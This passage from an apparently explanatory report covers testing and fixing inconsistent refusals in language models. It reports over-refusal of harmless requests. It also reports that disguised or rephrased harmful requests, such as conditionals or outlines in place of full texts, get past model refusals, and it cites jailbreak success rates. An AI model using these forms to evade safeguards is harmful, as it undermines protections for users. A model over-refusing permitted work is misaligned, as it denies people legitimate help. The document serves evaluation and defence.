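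The study describes this as committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds. If that's right, the stated grounds may be weak evidence of what made the model refuse. In one example, pushing a model's internal state along the knowledge-specific or safety-specific direction changed the kind of reason it gave. But the main set includes only requests that all six models refused and controls that all six answered. Models might handle borderline requests differently, and those are the ones they refuse in one form and answer in another.

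A model's stated reason for refusing is still useful as a hypothesis. If the model says it won't help conceal the removals, the evaluator can take the concealment out of the request and check whether the model still refuses.

### Telling the causes apart

Most evaluators can't look inside the model they are testing, so they have to separate the possible causes by changing requests and comparing the replies. Ruling out chance is a good first step because it needs no new requests. After that, the main difficulty is that a single rewrite can change several things at once, as Jordan's rewrites changed both the deliverable and the wording.

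To separate two causes, the evaluator can test every combination of them. For the psychologist, the evaluator would request the full section and the bullet points, each as a command and as a polite question, with the same background in all four requests. If changing the command to a question reduces refusals by the same amount for both deliverables, grammar has its own effect. If it reduces refusals only for the full section, the two causes interact, much as harm and phrasing seem to in the small Gemma model. In that case, neither grammar nor deliverable fully explains the refusals, and the report should give all four refusal rates.

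The harmless twins need to go through the same tests, to show whether the cause affects honest users as well.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Test that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on detail | The model withholds the restricted detail in every form and supplies the rest | Put the detail into the short form and take it out of the long one. Refusals should follow the detail. |
| Type of deliverable | The model refuses a finished product more often than notes with the same content | Keep the content, grammar and length the same, and change only what the user asks for |
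| Grammar | Refusals change between commands, questions and conditionals that ask for the same thing | Keep the deliverable fixed, use several wordings of each grammatical form, and leave out questions about acceptability |
| Type of task | The model handles the same text differently when asked to translate, summarise or rewrite it | Combine every task with every text, including harmless texts |
| Earlier turns | The gap appears or changes only when other messages come first | Send the same final request cold, after unrelated turns of similar length, and after a refusal |
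| Chance | Two runs of one wording disagree about as often as runs of two different forms | Run each wording at least five times and compare the flip rate with the model's self-disagreement |

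## Reducing the inconsistency and retesting

Once testing has identified a likely cause, the developer can choose a remedy. If a filter causes the gap, the developer should adjust it, because retraining the model won't change the filter. If the cause is a standing instruction to be brief, simply deleting it may be enough. If the policy doesn't specify whether an outline is allowed, someone has to decide that before the model is retrained, or it will be trained on a guess.

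It is harder to correct a cause inside the model, because training that fixes one error often makes the other more common.

### Training on more varied requests

If refusals depend on grammar, the developer can train the model on harmful requests in more grammatical forms. Klerings and colleagues tried this alongside their commands-only training of Llama 3.1 8B. Both runs used a tenth of the instruction data published for Tulu 3, and about 1% of the examples concerned safety. For the second run, a larger Llama model reworded the safety examples into a mix of forms. The table shows how many harmful requests got at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

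| Form of request | Safety examples all commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 49% | 13% |

With the remedy, the worst-case rate fell from 85%, for conditionals, to 23%, for commands. Klerings and colleagues report a fall to 8%, but that is the new rate for conditionals, which were no longer the worst form. The average over the eight forms fell from 41% to about 12%.

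The model probably got worse at refusing commands because the varied examples replaced some of the examples of refused commands, while most of the ordinary training data still consisted of commands that the model should obey. A developer could try adding the new forms without removing the old ones.

The training didn't noticeably harm general ability. Compared with the commands-only run, scores on four tests of knowledge, instruction-following, common sense and arithmetic changed by between −0.9 and +2.7 points. But Klerings and colleagues don't report how often the retrained model refused harmless requests, so the main likely drawback is unknown. They present the experiment as a test of the cause rather than a general fix for finished models.

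Defences designed for other weaknesses may not help much. One such defence trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the largest gap between commands and other forms only from 25 points to 19.

The same approach might work when refusals depend on whether the user asks for a full text, an outline or notes. The developer would add refused requests for all three, along with answered requests for the honest version of each. The experiment didn't test this, so it is an extrapolation from the grammar result.

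### Changing how the example refusals are written

A model that refuses harmless requests because they contain alarming words may have learned this partly from the wording of its example refusals. These usually open with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety replies were written. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless look-alikes and two sets of harmful requests:

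| Safety replies in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 60% and 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% and 46% | 2% and 4% |

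Removing the refusal sentence greatly reduced over-refusal, and the other models showed the same trend. The "Thank you" result suggests that much of the harm comes from opening every safety reply the same way, even when the opening has nothing to do with refusing.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kim restored the refusal sentence only in replies to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "money". The share of harmless questions containing that word that the model answered then fell by 6 to 24 percentage points. The 24-point fall, for "money", is misleading because the share for those questions fell by 18 points even when a different word was chosen. With only 50 questions per word, the 6-point fall amounts to three questions.

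Safety fell slightly, if at all. Harmful answers rose from 2% to 6% on one of the sets above, and from 0% to 6% on the same set for Mistral 7B. On four sets of harmful requests that included disguised ones, the averages for these two models barely changed. Average scores on six ability tests also changed by no more than about a point.

A model trained on reasons alone may explain why something is dangerous without making clear that it is declining. Anthropic's rule requires Claude to make that clear. Putting the refusal sentence at the end of the reply still tells the user about the refusal and, in Llama, preserved more than half of the improvement from removing that sentence.

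These experiments measured over-refusal, not whether a model treats different forms of the same request consistently. They are most relevant when a model wrongly refuses the full text because of its wording, and they offer no remedy for an outline that reveals content the model should withhold.

### Training for the same decision in both forms

A developer can also train a model directly to treat two versions of a request alike, which researchers call *consistency training*. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests that a model refused when plain but answered when disguised, and trained the model to give the disguised request the same refusal it gave the plain one. On one benchmark, the share of disguised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

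The model also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, answering 75.5% of them after this training. With a variant that matches the model's internal states instead of its words, it answered 88.3%, but 38.1% of disguised harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 5.7% for the main method on the same tests. Irpan and colleagues added no examples to counter over-refusal, and expect that adding some would make the model refuse fewer harmless requests.

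Consistency training teaches a model to copy whichever reply the developer chooses, so it can also make the model consistently unsafe. To adapt it to matched sets, the developer would first need to determine what the policy requires for each pair. For a leak, the refusal of the full text becomes the target for the outline request. For an over-refusal, the model should learn to answer the request for the full text. The outline can't serve as the target because it isn't a finished text, so someone has to supply one. Pairs where the difference is justified should be left out of this training.

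Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the method so that the model learns from replies it is currently producing, instead of a fixed set collected beforehand. The model writes a reply to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the plain request, then scores each word of that reply. Training reduces the average of

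log P(word | disguised request, model in training) − log P(word | plain request, frozen copy)

where each probability also depends on the words already written. The model therefore becomes less likely to write words that the frozen copy would have found improbable.

Han and colleagues tested this on three open models, using a separate attacking model trained against each. On unseen harmful requests, the attacks succeeded about 12% and 4% of the time against two Qwen models trained with the older method, but 0% and 1% with the new one. (The figures for the older method in their abstract and introduction don't agree with these or with each other.) On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, both methods stopped nearly all attacks, but the older one caused significantly more over-refusal and cut accuracy on three ability tests to single digits. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability.

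So the drawbacks of consistency training depend heavily on how the developer does the training. Neither study tested whether the training makes a model treat an essay and its outline alike.

### Instructions at the time of use

When a model can recognise misconduct but helps anyway, the simplest remedy is to tell it to check requests for misconduct. Meguimtsop and Acuna tested two standing instructions on eight models. One required the model to state, before responding, whether fulfilling the request would assist misconduct. The other listed ten principles of responsible research and prohibited the model from helping to violate them.

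Refusals of dishonest requests rose from 58% to 87% with the first instruction and 86% with the second. False refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 6% and 4%. The false refusals look minor beside the gains, but most real requests are proper. Suppose a research service receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are improper:

| | No instruction | Assess first | Reminder of principles |
|---|---|---|---|
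| Improper requests refused | 29 | 43.5 | 43 |
| Improper requests answered | 21 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Proper requests refused | 19 | 57 | 38 |
| Share of all refusals that are wrong | 40% | 57% | 47% |

Compared with no instruction, the reminder stops 14 more improper requests and wrongly refuses 19 more proper ones. Many services would accept that tradeoff. Telling the model to assess first stops, on average, only half a request more than the reminder and wrongly refuses another 19 proper ones, so the reminder looks like the better choice here. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so each count of false refusals could be off by about five.

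The reminder's tradeoff gets worse as improper requests get rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were improper, the model would refuse about 3 more of them with the reminder, but also about 20 more proper ones. Everyday questions would probably draw fewer false refusals, though, because the proper requests in this test come from the same scenarios as the improper ones.

Both instructions helped most with covert requests, so they made most of the models more consistent. Refusals of the most covert requests rose from 33% to 76% when models assessed first and to 71% with the reminder. But the size of the increase varied a lot between models. Assessing first raised DeepSeek V3.2's refusals of these requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31.1%. A developer therefore has to test an instruction on the model it will be used with.

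### Steering by type of task

If a model wrongly refuses some tasks more than others, a developer with access to its internal states could adjust those states separately for each task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* compared this with removing the general refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Before | General direction removed | Steered by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |
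| Correct refusals of harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Steering by task did better on both measures, but it still removed more than half of the correct refusals. A model that refuses only 30% of harmful requests isn't fit for general use, even if it translates well.

The evidence is also thin. The original task set contained 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, and the results come from single runs on a small model. The paper recommends using the method only for tasks that a developer has defined in advance and can confidently identify as harmless. It also recommends testing the method before deployment on unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks, and checking for cases where the steering switches on by mistake.

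### Safeguards outside the model

Even with the reminder, the model would help with 7 of the 50 improper requests. A reviewer may still catch a misleading methods section that results. But when helping with even one request could contribute to serious harm, the developer needs safeguards that don't rely on the model refusing.

Developers can run a separate check on the reply for restricted content, whatever form the user asked for. Monitoring across conversations can detect someone collecting that content in harmless-looking pieces. Developers can also limit who has access and send uncertain cases to a person. For scientific work, Meguimtsop and Acuna suggest monitoring what AI agents do, verifying where data came from, checking outputs against integrity rules and involving human reviewers, but they haven't tested these safeguards.

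If a model leaks in 2% of cases and a filter misses 10% of leaks, only 0.2% of cases get past both, provided the failures are independent. They may well not be, because an unusual request could cause both to fail. The developer should therefore test the model and the filter together as well as separately. The filter's false alarms are also a drawback.

### Running the retest

The retest needs matched sets that nobody used to choose or tune the remedy. The evaluator should hold back whole aims, not just a few paraphrases of each, because the model may have learned an aim from the remaining paraphrases. The evaluator should preferably hold back some forms as well, since a test using only commands would have made the commands-only model look perfect.

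The retest should cover both the old and new models, in the same period and under the same conditions. Retesting only the requests that failed the first time would exaggerate the improvement, because of regression to the mean. Rerunning the original sets is still useful for finding new errors in cases the model used to handle correctly.

For each form, the evaluator then counts over-refusals among the requests that the policy permits and wrong answers among those it forbids. The form gap alone can't show whether a remedy worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the aims are permitted and half are forbidden in both forms:

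| Model | Permitted requests refused (full text / outline) | Forbidden requests answered (full text / outline) | Form gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 30% / 10% | 20% / 60% | 30 points |
| Refuses everything | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0 points |
| Answers everything | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0 points |
| Well corrected | 4% / 3% | 10% / 12% | 1.5 points |

The two useless models have the smallest form gaps. An evaluator can identify them by calculating Youden's J for each form, comparing forbidden requests with permitted ones. J is zero for both useless models, but for the well-corrected model it is 0.86 for full texts and 0.85 for outlines.

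*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) shows the value of counting both failures to refuse and wrongful refusals. One trained version of a model did not act on badly supported claims in any of the 40 tests that pressed it to do so. It also wrongly refused only 3 of 281 well-formed claims, so it was not simply refusing everything. Another version wrongly refused 91.1% of the well-formed claims.

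Retests need separate results for each form of request and each type of deliverable, because an average can hide a new problem, such as the rise from 0% to 23% for commands after the grammar training.

The retest also has to be large enough to support the claim. If a model leaks in none of n independent tests, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 3% after 100 tests with no leaks and about 1% after 300.

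### What to report

A published result should give readers enough information to judge the remedy and repeat the test:

- the exact model version, test dates, access route, settings and standing instructions
- the policy and its edition, who applied it, and how many cases they left undecided
- the number of aims, matched sets, paraphrases and runs, and how well the raters agreed that the requests matched
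- how the evaluator graded partial answers and silent substitutes, and how often the judge model agreed with people on each form
- refusal, over-refusal and leak rates for each form before and after the remedy, with classifier blocks counted separately
- the form gap with its confidence interval, and the flip rate beside the model's self-disagreement
- results for harmless twins, clearly harmful requests and length controls
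- what the remedy changed, which requests the developer used to tune it, and its effect on general ability

The public report should give only the rates and broad categories of leaks. Testers should send the wordings that produced the leaks, and the model's replies, privately to the developer.
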